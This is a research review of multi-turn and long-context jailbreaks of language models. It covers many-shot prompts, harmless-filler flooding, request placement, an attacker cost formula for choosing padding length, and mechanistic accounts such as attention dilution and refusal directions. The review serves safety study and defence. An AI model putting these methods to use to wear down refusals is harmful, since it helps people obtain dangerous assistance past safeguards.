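Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI tested them on a new set of difficult conversations based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new GPT-5's responses were acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version.

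OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains in long conversations, where safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company did not give the starting rates, so the 50%, if it is a relative increase, could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. All of these figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and they are hard to combine into a single trend because the tests differ.

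The May announcement also describes a somewhat different failure from the one in August 2025. In the August example, a model that had responded safely became less careful as the conversation went on. The May announcement concerns requests that look ordinary until the model connects them with signs of distress many messages earlier. Those signs should make the model more careful, but they may have too little effect. A filter that reads one message at a time would miss these cases for the same reason it misses Crescendo.

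A person in crisis doesn't delete refusals or restart the conversation to find an approach that works. Attack success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often safeguards fail for ordinary users. OpenAI's reliability figures also don't measure how well ChatGPT would withstand someone who keeps adjusting the attack.

### Many turns, few tokens

Most of the conversations in these studies were short, which suggests that multi-turn attacks don't depend on making the context long. Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 user messages, an average of between five and six each. Yang and colleagues mainly tested two turns and never used more than five. Crescendo's automated conversations stopped at ten rounds.

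These studies mostly report turns, not tokens. As a rough estimate, ten turns with 50-token user messages and 500-token replies come to 5,500 tokens. By comparison, a many-shot prompt that Russinovich and colleagues built with 128 examples came to about 33,000 tokens. That was too long for the 8,000-token version of GPT-4, so they switched to one with a larger window and cut the number of examples to 100. A single turn can also fill 100,000 tokens if the user pastes in a novel.

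Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, ran the most direct test of whether splitting a request over several turns is enough to make a jailbreak more successful. They disguised harmful requests with a word-substitution code, then sent each one either as a single message or as the same text divided among several. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the divided ones 24.1%. The researchers labelled the answers to 382 prompts by hand, and a gap of three points is small for a sample of that size.

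Individual models differed more than the averages suggest. Among the prompts that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only when divided and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third of the successful prompts worked only as a single message, and none worked only when divided. If the researchers split their prompts evenly among the models, each model received about 48, so the Claude percentages may represent only a dozen or two successes. They still suggest that a safety test in one format can miss failures in the other. The result applies to disguised requests, because undisguised ones almost never worked in either format in early trials.

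*M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts. In many cases, the condensed prompts succeeded at least as often as the original conversations. An attacker who already has the right content therefore does not always need multiple turns. Multiple turns may still help in finding that content, since each condensed prompt came from a conversation that someone had already worked out.

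Attacks in *MultiBreak* (2026) succeeded more often in longer conversations, which ran to six turns. This seems to support a stronger role for turns, but each extra turn also adds text and another step towards the goal, and the single-message attacks used for comparison were worded differently. Any of these could explain the rise.

The swearing experiment is better evidence on this point, despite its small scale. Changing how the final request referred to the word cut compliance from 99.9% to under 1%, while the length stayed almost constant. Together with the results from divided and condensed prompts, this suggests that short multi-turn attacks work mainly because of what the context contains, especially text the model has already written.

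Very long conversations of the kind OpenAI described are harder to interpret, because the number of turns, the amount of text and the model's record of going along with the user all grow together. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to keep the request the same and add unrelated text.

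## Flooding a prompt with harmless text, 2025

In 2025, two teams tested whether long stretches of harmless text could weaken refusals, and both found that they could in at least some models. The teams disagreed on whether the text had to be related to the request, and differences between their experiments make the disagreement hard to settle.

Flooding in this sense depends on volume, while some jailbreaks with similar names depend on complexity. *InfoFlood* (Yadav, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reworded requests in dense, convoluted prose, which worked best at about 190 to 270 words and less well when longer. *Cognitive Overload Attack* (Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi, 2024) gave models distracting tasks before the harmful question.

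### Harmful, safe and meaningless filler

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined which features of a many-shot prompt make it work. Their main experiments used six open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts were up to 128,000 tokens long, the most these models support. Each began with an instruction, continued with filler and ended with one of 50 harmful requests. The researchers chose requests that models refused when given an ordinary instruction and no filler. They ran each test five times, reordering the filler each time.

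Kim and colleagues first varied the number of examples while holding the total length constant. At 128,000 tokens, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 70B was 88% with 128 long examples, 85% with 512 medium ones and 80% with 2,048 short ones. Because a sixteenfold increase in the number of examples changed the success rate so little, they concluded that context length was the main factor.

The number of examples mattered far more in shorter prompts. At about 8,000 tokens, the same model's rate was 6% with 8 long examples, 2% with 32 medium ones and 68% with 128 short ones. Kim and colleagues describe this as a shift in the length at which the attack stops working.

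The researchers then varied the filler. They used harmful questions with answers, harmless ones, an even mixture of the two, and a single question and answer repeated hundreds of times. They also tried essays by the investor Paul Graham and lorem ipsum, a mock-Latin placeholder text. The table gives attack success rates for three of the models. With no filler, the rates were about 3% for Llama 3.1 70B, 2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 10% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

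| Filler | Llama 70B, 8,000 tokens | Llama 70B, 128,000 tokens | Llama 8B, 8,000 tokens | Llama 8B, 128,000 tokens | Qwen 7B, 8,000 tokens | Qwen 7B, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 2.0% | 84.8% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 86.6% |
| Half harmful, half safe | 2.0% | 67.7% | 2.0% | 0% | 8.0% | 50.0% |
| Safe examples | 44.5% | 33.1% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 70.8% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 21.2% | 79.1% | 32.8% | 0.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
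| One safe example, repeated | 68.4% | 84.5% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| Essays | 91.3% | 14.7% | 44.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 67.6% |
| Mock-Latin questions and answers | 47.0% | 76.0% | 28.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Continuous mock Latin | 56.0% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 5.2% | 2.0% | 18.4% |

At 8,000 tokens, every kind of harmless filler worked better on the two Llama models than a varied set of harmful examples did.

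The table gives less support to the idea that length matters more than content. At 128,000 tokens, the rate on Llama 3.1 70B was 14.7% with essays and 95.3% with mock Latin, although both are harmless. Llama 3.1 8B was most vulnerable at middling lengths and almost immune at the maximum, so longer prompts were not always worse for safety. The results for repeated examples are less certain than the others because they varied a good deal between runs. The standard deviation was 26 percentage points for the repeated harmful example on Llama 3.1 70B at full length.

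Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaks, which may explain why harmful examples had so little effect on the Llama models at 8,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, before Meta trained it as an assistant. Harmful examples worked better than safe ones on the base version, as one would expect from in-context learning. The assistant version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to safe ones. Meta's training may have taught the model to resist a long run of harmful answers but not long prompts in general.

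If so, the finding that harmfulness doesn't matter may apply mainly to models with this kind of training. Evidence from the study's one commercial model, Gemini 1.5 Pro with its filters switched off, partly supports this. With 512 varied harmful examples, the success rate was 31%, compared with 3% for a repeated safe example and 1% for a repeated harmful one. Essays raised the rate from 16% to 49% in fairly short prompts, but it was below 1% in the longest prompts.

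The subject of the examples also made no consistent difference, whereas Anthropic had found that mixing subjects helped. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples could explain the different results. They took theirs from public datasets, which developers may already have used in safety training, while Anthropic generated new ones.

### A curve that falls and rises again

Kim and colleagues found a much less regular pattern than Anthropic's smooth power-law curve. When prompts contained harmful examples and an instruction designed to weaken refusals, the attack's success rate typically peaked at 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, and in some models rose again near the maximum length.

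Llama 3.1 70B is the clearest case. Its rate rose from 3% with no examples to 49% with two, stayed between zero and about 4% from 8 to 256 examples, and jumped to 85% with 512. Qwen 2.5 7B had a similar jump at 512 examples. In the other four models, the final rise was small or absent. Their rates at 512 examples were 14% for Qwen 2.5 14B, 4% for Qwen 2.5 72B and zero for the two smaller Llamas. With essays as filler, the early peak came later, at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

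The two sets of results don't necessarily contradict each other, because Anthropic fitted its curve to the probability of a harmful answer written in advance. When Kim and colleagues measured this probability for Llama 3.1 8B, it rose steadily as they added examples, while the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range.

The fall in the middle may have occurred because adding filler moved the instruction, at the start of the prompt, further from the request at the end and so weakened its effect. In one test, the researchers used a well-known jailbreak as the instruction. On Llama 3.1 8B it succeeded 28% of the time without examples, 93% with two and never with 16 or more, so the added text had apparently cancelled the jailbreak. However, the filler in that test was harmful, so resistance to harmful examples could also explain the result.

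The rise at the end is harder to interpret because it comes at the edge of the context window, where a model may behave erratically in other ways. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and it matched the correct labels about 96% of the time on a test set. But they instructed it mainly to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected the request. The reported attack success rates are therefore closer to non-refusal rates, and some of the answers at 128,000 tokens might have been little use to an attacker.

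### What an adversarial instruction adds

The study's main limitation is the instruction at the start of the prompt. Kim and colleagues tried three kinds. One described an ordinary helpful chatbot, one told the model to play an AI with no restrictions, and one was the well-known jailbreak. They used the role-playing instruction for all their comparisons of filler because it showed the rises and falls most clearly.

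Under the ordinary instruction, even attacks that used harmful examples succeeded at most 10% of the time on every model at lengths up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the success rate reached 92% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 78% for Llama 3.1 70B and 22% for Qwen 2.5 14B, but stayed below 5% for the other three models.

The researchers tested harmless filler only with an instruction to ignore the rules, and they tested the ordinary instruction only with harmful examples. Their results therefore show that harmless text can strengthen a jailbreak that usually fails by itself. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adding essays raised the jailbreak's success rate from about 4% to 44%. The results don't show whether mock Latin or essays would get a harmful answer out of a model without the instruction to ignore the rules.

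### A plain request in a long text

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to that missing condition in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*. They put a harmful request at the start of a prompt and followed it with harmless educational text that a small model had written on a related subject. The text did not contain the answer to the request, and the prompt included no instruction to ignore safety rules.

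The researchers tested four models on 80 requests from HarmBench. Separate software judged each answer, and the attack success rate counts only answers that carried out the harmful task. For comparison, the table includes the team's results for two existing attacks on the same models, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR. In PAIR, a model repeatedly rewrites the request.

| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | Many-shot | PAIR |
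|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% | 15.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% | 41.3% |

The rise is large for Llama 3.1 8B but amounts to about five requests out of 80 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Many-shot prompts worked much better on Gemini. Shah and colleagues couldn't say why the rise was so small for Gemini, since Google has not published the details of its safety training.

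As the harmless text grew longer, Mistral 7B refused less often but also carried out fewer of the harmful tasks, so the two measures of success moved in opposite directions. A direct request worked better on Mistral than any of the three attacks, so it means little that the long text beat the other two.

The comparison with PAIR is also weaker than it looks. Shah and colleagues had each target model rewrite the requests used against it, so PAIR was limited by the ability of a small model. On Llama and Gemini, the rewritten requests did worse than the originals.

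Even without an attack, three of the four models each carried out nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, and Mistral carried out more than half. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much a long text would weaken a model that refuses almost all harmful requests. Three of the models are also small, with only 7 or 8 billion weights.

Shah and colleagues argue that the attack is hard to detect because the added text contains nothing a filter would find suspicious, but they don't report testing it against one. The harmful request still appears in plain words, so a filter that checked the opening of the prompt separately might well catch it.

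### Attempts and tokens

A long prompt costs more to process than a short one, so an attacker might do better by sending the bare request many times. Shah and colleagues compared the two strategies for a fixed number of tokens:

N = B / (P + L)

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

- N is the number of attempts the attacker can afford.
- B is the total number of tokens the attacker can send.
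- P is the length of the request, which the researchers set at 100 tokens.
- L is the length of the added text.
- p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, which depends on L.

For example, an attacker limited to 10,000 tokens could send 100 bare requests, or nine requests with 1,000 tokens of added text each. If each bare request had a 1% chance of success, the attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the added text raised the chance per request to 15%, nine attempts would give a 77% chance of at least one success. The 1% and 15% figures are made up for illustration, and the researchers estimated the real ones by running each request 100 times.

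Adding some text was better than adding none at every budget tested. The best length was 1,000 tokens for a budget of 10,000 tokens, and 10,000 tokens for a budget of 50,000. The larger budget allows only about five attempts at that length, so a service that looks for users who repeat the same refused request dozens of times could miss this kind of attack. The calculation leaves out the cost of writing the text, on the grounds that an attacker can do this once with a cheap model.

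### Where the request stands

Shah and colleagues also placed the request at different positions within 20,000 tokens of text. For both models in this test, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the attack worked best with the request at the beginning.

For Llama, the attack's success rate and the non-refusal rate both fell steadily as the request moved towards the end of the text. Qwen refused least often when the request was between a quarter and halfway through, but it also gave the fewest harmful answers there. It seems to have missed the request, so it neither refused nor complied. Counting only refusals would have made this position wrongly appear the most dangerous.

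The team found a similar effect of position in a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o. The agent's prompt contained its task, a list of possible actions, a description of the current page and a record of its earlier actions. Moving a harmful task from the end of the prompt to the beginning raised the success rate, whether the task was in plain words or disguised by one of several existing jailbreaks. This test changed the order of the prompt but not its length. Studies that padded agents' contexts, such as *When Refusals Fail* (2025), measured the effect of length more directly.

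Shah and colleagues advise developers to put the user's request after any long document. This takes almost no effort, but it works only where the product keeps the document and the request in separate fields, since a user who types both into one message can arrange them in any order. In a long conversation or agent task, a request placed at the end also gets farther from the end as replies and tool results are added after it.

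Putting the harmful request last doesn't guarantee a refusal either. Many-shot prompts end with the request, as did every prompt in the study by Kim and colleagues, including those that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Related and unrelated text

The two studies appear to contradict each other on whether unrelated text works. Kim and colleagues found that essays and mock Latin worked even though they had nothing to do with the requests. Shah and colleagues found that random HTML had much less effect than related text.

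Differences in the models tested can't fully explain this, because Shah and colleagues ran their comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, which Kim and colleagues also tested. In that model, continuous mock Latin raised the success rate from 2% to 42% at about 16,000 tokens.

The designs of the two experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Kim and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opening instruction | Told the model to ignore its restrictions | None of this kind |
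| Position of the request | After the filler | Before the filler |
| Unrelated filler | Essays, mock Latin, safe examples | Random HTML |
| What counted as success | Mainly whether the model accepted the request | Whether the answer carried out the harmful task |
| Requests | 50 that models had refused | 80 from HarmBench, some of which the models already answered |

The most important difference is probably the instruction to drop restrictions. A model given that instruction may be so close to complying that almost any added text is enough. Without it, the added text may have to make the request look like part of a legitimate task, which educational material on the same subject could do and random code could not.

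The position of the request could also matter. When it comes first, the model may treat the unrelated text that follows as irrelevant and answer as if it had received only the request. Shah and colleagues suggest something similar about where the model directs its attention. When the request comes last, the model has to process all the filler before reaching it.

The stricter measure of success may also have hidden part of HTML's effect. If random code made the model refuse less often but also give worse answers, the attack success rate would barely change.

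These explanations are guesses, since neither team varied the instruction, the position and the kind of filler together. A fairly small experiment could do so, using both kinds of instruction, both positions and both kinds of filler, with the same requests and judge throughout.

### Ordinary documents

A third study from the same year, *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), built a benchmark of 1,543 harmful tasks, each attached to real web documents on a related subject. It used no adversarial instruction or generated filler. The documents averaged 5,424 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens. One task was to write a false message about share prices, and it came with a study of how Americans use the term "fake news".

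The researchers tested 16 models on each task with and without the document. For the tests with the document, they placed the task before it in one prompt and after it in another, and counted the model as safe only if both answers were safe. All 16 did worse with the documents, and every model outside the Claude 3.5 family scored below 55%.

Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which required two safe answers with the document but only one without it. If the document had no effect and the two answers were independent, the expected score would be the square of the score without the document. The third column of the table gives this figure, calculated from the published rates.

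| Model | Safe without document | Expected from scoring alone | Safe with document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 59.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.2% | 52.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.6% | 58.7% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 30.9% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |

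A model's two answers are probably similar in practice, so the scoring should lower the rate by less than this. It could still explain much of the drop in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, but not the collapse of the two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The small models did about as well as GPT-4o on short tasks and far worse with a document, so a short safety test would have been a poor guide to their behaviour.

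The tasks were also milder on average than those in HarmBench. Some involved one-sided political writing, such as rewriting an article to claim that all wars are just. The average safety rate was 46% for answering questions and below 30% for writing, rewriting, brainstorming and summarising. Three GPT-4o mini models together served as the judge and agreed with human labels 92% of the time.

To separate the effect of content from that of length, Lu and colleagues gave four models the same 400 tasks with no document, with random words, with a document on a different subject and with the original document. The three kinds of text were equally long. All four models were least safe with the original document, and about as safe with random words as with the unrelated document.

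This supports the finding of Shah and colleagues that related text does more damage. But the difference was large for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and fairly small for the two Llama 3.1 models, in which random words did nearly as much harm as a relevant document. The Llama results, obtained without any adversarial instruction, are closer to those of Kim and colleagues. They conflict somewhat with those of Shah and colleagues, who found a clear difference between related and unrelated text in Llama 3.1 8B.

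The models split into the same groups when document length varied. Lu and colleagues took 200 tasks with documents of more than 8,000 words and cut the documents to various lengths, keeping the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed, so calling the effect flooding would be misleading for these two models.

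In one case, GPT-4o mini listed methods of attacking computer systems that were not in the document it had been given. It refused the same task without the document. Lu and colleagues suggest that a document on a dangerous subject makes the model's related knowledge more accessible. They also describe cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B complied when the task came before the document and responded safely when it came after. This matches the advice to put requests last, but the researchers chose these examples to illustrate the point and gave no overall rates for the two positions.

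Adding the stronger of two published safety reminders to the prompt raised the safety rate with documents from 40% to 95% for GPT-4o and from 13% to 84% for Llama 3.1 8B. The open models were still safer without the documents. Lu and colleagues gave no figures for over-refusal, which a strong reminder could easily increase.

### Safety training on short prompts

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already used the name *LongSafety* for an unrelated project, which consists of 17,000 training examples averaging 40,900 tokens and a multiple-choice test called LongSafetyBench. The test measures whether a model recognises harmful material and picks a safe response, so its scores are not comparable with those of Lu and colleagues.

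The project's most useful result comes from comparing two training methods. In the first, the researchers trained models on safety questions with long contexts. In the second, they kept the same questions and answers but removed the contexts, and added ordinary long-context training. Models trained with the second method improved less on the long safety test. Combining safety training on short prompts with general long-context training apparently isn't enough to make models behave safely in long prompts, at least for the small open models in this comparison.

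Most models in these studies date from 2024, and there is less evidence on how later ones respond to flooding. The fragment tests in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* covered 15 models, which generally refused harmful requests stated outright but refused less often when they had to piece the request together, particularly in longer contexts. The models could often find and combine the fragments in harmless versions of the task, so when they failed to refuse, it was probably because they did not recognise the assembled request as harmful. Letting them reason for longer improved refusals somewhat but required more computation.

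## Why extra text might weaken refusals

There are four main explanations for the effect of flooding, and all could be partly true. The added text may draw the model's attention away from the request, or safety training may not prepare models for long prompts. A long context may also teach the model a habit of answering, or weaken an internal signal that leads to refusals.

Much of the evidence is correlational. Researchers lengthen a prompt and find that the model's attention to the request and its refusals fall together, which doesn't show that one causes the other. They can learn more from an intervention, such as raising the model's attention to the request to see whether it refuses again. Few studies have done this, and most of those used small open models.

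### Diluted attention

A transformer consists of layers, each with several attention heads. Before the model writes a token, each head scores every token in the context for relevance, then takes more information from those with higher scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

A token that scores 5 points above another gets e^5, or about 148, times its weight. Because the weights add up to 1, every extra token, even an irrelevant one, takes a little weight from the others.

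Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens, each scoring 5 points above all the other tokens, which are tied. With n other tokens, the request's share of the weight is 20 × 148 / (20 × 148 + n).

| Other tokens | Request's share of attention | Lead needed to keep a 75% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 7.3 |
| 100,000 | 3% | 9.6 |

The last column shows that a head can make up for ten times as much text by raising the request's lead by 2.3 points. A model could in principle learn to do this, so dilution isn't inevitable.

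Real heads are also less uniform than this one. Their scores depend on the position and content of each token, so a passage on the same subject as the request may score nearly as high as the request itself, and would then take far more weight than the same amount of unrelated text. Different heads respond to different things, and a few that keep most of their weight on the request might be enough to preserve a refusal.

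### Dilution in safety classifiers

*LongGuard* provides the best test of dilution, although it covers separate safety classifiers, not chat models. It placed unsafe passages in Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 words to about 32,000. The average share of unsafe passages that 15 classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%. When it filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe passage, which avoided dilution, the share fell only from 85% to 68%. Dilution therefore seems to explain most of the drop, but not all.

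The researchers also measured attention to the unsafe passage in six of the classifiers. Attention fell by a factor of three to five while the text grew 128-fold, so these models offset much of the potential dilution. Detection fell along with attention, even after a statistical correction for length.

Two interventions support a causal role for attention. Hiding the filler from the classifiers raised detection from 48% to 70%. Detection fell to 24% when they could see only random filler of the same length as the unsafe passage, so the gain didn't come from shortening the text. In the second intervention, an eightfold increase in attention to the unsafe passage, applied to the 5% of heads that picked it out most consistently, raised detection by 6.4 points. The same change to random heads had almost no effect. The 6.4-point gain was less than a third of the gain from hiding the filler, so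 weaker attention in these heads explains only part of the problem.

### Why refusals might fail first

Dilution alone doesn't explain why a model would lose its ability to refuse before its ability to answer, since it has to process the request to do either. If dilution affected both equally, long prompts would produce confused answers rather than harmful ones. Something like this happened to Mistral 7B in the study by Shah and colleagues, but Llama 3.1 8B carried out many more harmful tasks with the long text.

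One possible reason is that models answer by default and refuse only when they find evidence of harm. The classifiers in *LongGuard* show a similar imbalance. Their average detection of unsafe text fell by about 50 points, but their recognition of safe text fell by only 1.3. A chat model might likewise retain enough information to identify the task but not enough to recognise it as harmful.

Extra text might also weaken refusals because a refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to how models learn from sample refusals. Once a sample has begun with an apology, the rest is easy to predict, so training mainly changes the opening. If a long context makes the model begin by complying, its training has done little to make it refuse later in the reply. The researchers did not test prompt length,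 so the link to flooding is a guess.

### Attention Slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured attention during jailbreaks in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 100 AdvBench requests. Just before the model wrote its first token, they measured how much attention the harmful request received in each attention head, with and without the jailbreak. They then divided the amount with the jailbreak by the amount without it. A ratio below 1 means that the jailbreak drew attention away from the request.

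The main test used an attack that adds a string of near-gibberish to the request and refines the string over 2,000 steps. During refinement, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 for Gemma 2 9B, and it also fell substantially for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The string was always 60 tokens long, so the fall came from changes in its content, not from added length.

The researchers found the same pattern with many-shot jailbreaking and with an attack that rewords the text around the request. However, they used only eight examples in the many-shot prompts because longer prompts exceeded the available computer memory, so the study provides little direct evidence about long contexts.

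Hu and colleagues then changed the models' attention by dividing the scores by a number below 1 before softmax, which widens the gaps between them. In the idealised head above, dividing by 0.5 would double the request's lead to 10 points and raise its share of attention among 100,000 other tokens from 3% to over 80%. They tested this on jailbreak prompts that had already worked, so the success rate without the change was 100% by design. The table also gives the share of ordinary tasks on which GPT-4 rated the model's answer above an older model's.

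| Model | Harmful answers after the change | Answers preferred before | Answers preferred after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

Some of the drop in harmful answers could be due to chance, since a prompt that works once may fail on the next attempt. A separate test avoided this problem by optimising the gibberish string against the modified models. The average success rate fell from 42% on the unmodified models to 23% at the strongest setting.

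Changing attention reduced harmful answers but may not have restored refusals. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, the change could also concentrate attention on the jailbreak text and make the model miss the request. The model might then write something harmless and off topic, which their measure counts as a successful defence.

### System prompts in long conversations

Attention may also shift away from the system prompt, which often contains safety instructions. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French, and the researchers checked every round whether it still followed that prompt. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its system prompt.

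Li and colleagues suggested that the system prompt was receiving less attention. They tracked its share of the attention in one head of a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the share would have fallen with every new token, whoever wrote it. They argue that the model's internal representation of its own text stays similar to that of the earlier text, while its representation of the other speaker's text can be very different.

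They described this as a co-occurrence and then tried an intervention. They raised the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Llama 2 70B then followed its instructions more closely but did worse on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation worked about as well, and better in later rounds, for a similar loss of ability.

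This is causal evidence about following instructions, but the researchers didn't test refusals. The chatbots also began to follow each other's instructions, which looks more like in-context learning than a simple loss of attention. More than two years later, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still described attention decay as a hypothesis.

A model doesn't always become less safe when its system prompt loses influence. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) used prompts to assign characters to models and found that the models became safer over long dialogues, returning to the level of safety they had without a character. Whether the loss of influence is dangerous depends on how the model behaves by default.

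Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tested a system prompt meant to prevent misuse. Working mainly with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, they inserted text from public-domain books between this prompt and a known jailbreak. The prompt gave good protection when the padding was short but less as it grew. Eventually, the model resisted the jailbreak less well than it did with the same padding and no system prompt.

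Dilution could explain why the protection faded but not why it reversed, since a system prompt that receives no attention should have no effect. The softmax arithmetic also applies directly to only a quarter of this model's layers, because the rest use a different form of attention. The test compared how often the jailbreak failed, so it can't show whether attention to the system prompt was the cause.

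### Safety training on short prompts

In a typical safety training example, a refusal directly follows a short harmful request. A model may learn to refuse such requests on their own but not when they are surrounded by 50,000 tokens of other text. Li and colleagues similarly blame the drift in their chatbots on training with single exchanges, although they did not test this.

This explanation is compatible with dilution. Heads could offset dilution by giving harmful text higher scores, but training on short prompts creates little pressure to do so. *LongGuard* provides some evidence that safety training can strengthen such heads. It compared six classifiers with the general-purpose models they were built from. Mostly the same heads picked out unsafe text in both, but more strongly in the classifiers.

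The training explanation could also account for some of the 18-point drop that remained without any dilution. The classifiers had been trained almost entirely on short text, so they may have worked less well at unfamiliar lengths. Limits on their input length could have had the same effect.

Huang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they changed the training itself, comparing safety training with and without long contexts. However, they measured the benefit with a multiple-choice test, which checks whether a model recognises a safe response rather than whether it refuses a request.

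Training on long prompts may also protect a model only against attacks that resemble those prompts, as seems to have happened when Meta trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaks. If this is typical, developers would need to vary the content of long training prompts as well as their length.

### A habit of answering

When a context is full of answered questions, in-context learning may make the model more likely to answer a harmful question, even if all the earlier ones were harmless. The same could happen in a long conversation where the assistant has helped with every request so far.

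A habit of answering explains the effect of other kinds of filler less well. In Kim and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 70B at 8,000 tokens, essays and continuous mock Latin, which contain no answered questions, weakened refusals more than varied harmless questions with answers did. The habit can't be the main cause with these fillers, though it may add to other effects in real conversations.

Some evidence suggests that changes in a model's behaviour can outlast the text that caused them. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured changes in the manner and output format of 23 models during long programming sessions. Compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, neither reversed the changes nor made them worse. If length alone had caused them, shortening the context should have reduced them. The summary may have preserved enough of the session to maintain the new behaviour. The study did not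 measure refusals, which might respond differently.

The subject of a conversation may matter too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes research by Lu and others (not the LongSafety benchmark team), who found a pattern in models' internal activity that corresponds to the usual assistant character. Models moved away from it during long conversations, especially when the user was vulnerable or the model discussed its own nature.

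### A weaker refusal signal

As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average these for harmful requests and for harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is called a refusal direction. Researchers can then roughly measure the model's tendency to refuse a new prompt by how strongly the prompt's activations point in this direction.

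*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2025) reports a refusal direction in the activations of Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This direction can control refusals. Removing it raised the share of harmful requests that the model carried out from 11% to 91%, and adding it reduced the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 94% to 1%.

To measure how the signal changed with the length of the reasoning, the researchers then placed the same harmless puzzle before every request and cut the model's reasoning about it to six lengths, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. The refusal signal for harmful requests weakened as the reasoning grew, especially in the later layers, while the signal for harmless requests stayed much the same. The pattern was similar in another model, GPT-OSS-20B.

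Zhao and colleagues call this "refusal dilution", but their attention measurements suggest that more than dilution was involved. The ratio of attention on the harmful request to attention on the puzzle's text fell as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Adding tokens to a softmax shrinks both shares by the same factor, so dilution alone would leave the ratio unchanged. The attention heads must have changed how they scored the two passages, perhaps because the model was still working on the puzzle.

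The researchers tested whether particular heads mattered by disabling six of those in which the ratio had fallen most clearly. This weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads did, so the signal depends partly on these heads. But the test doesn't show that their loss of attention causes refusals to fail after long reasoning. Restoring their attention at 47,000 tokens and checking whether refusals returned would be a better test.

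Lowet and Kurzeja tried something similar, adding a refusal direction at every token of their padded prompts. This protection remained effective as the padding grew, whereas the system prompt's did not. The result fits the idea that long text weakens an internal signal, but pushing a model towards refusal could work even if the cause were something else. Adding the direction also increased refusals of harmless requests by at least 10 percentage points.

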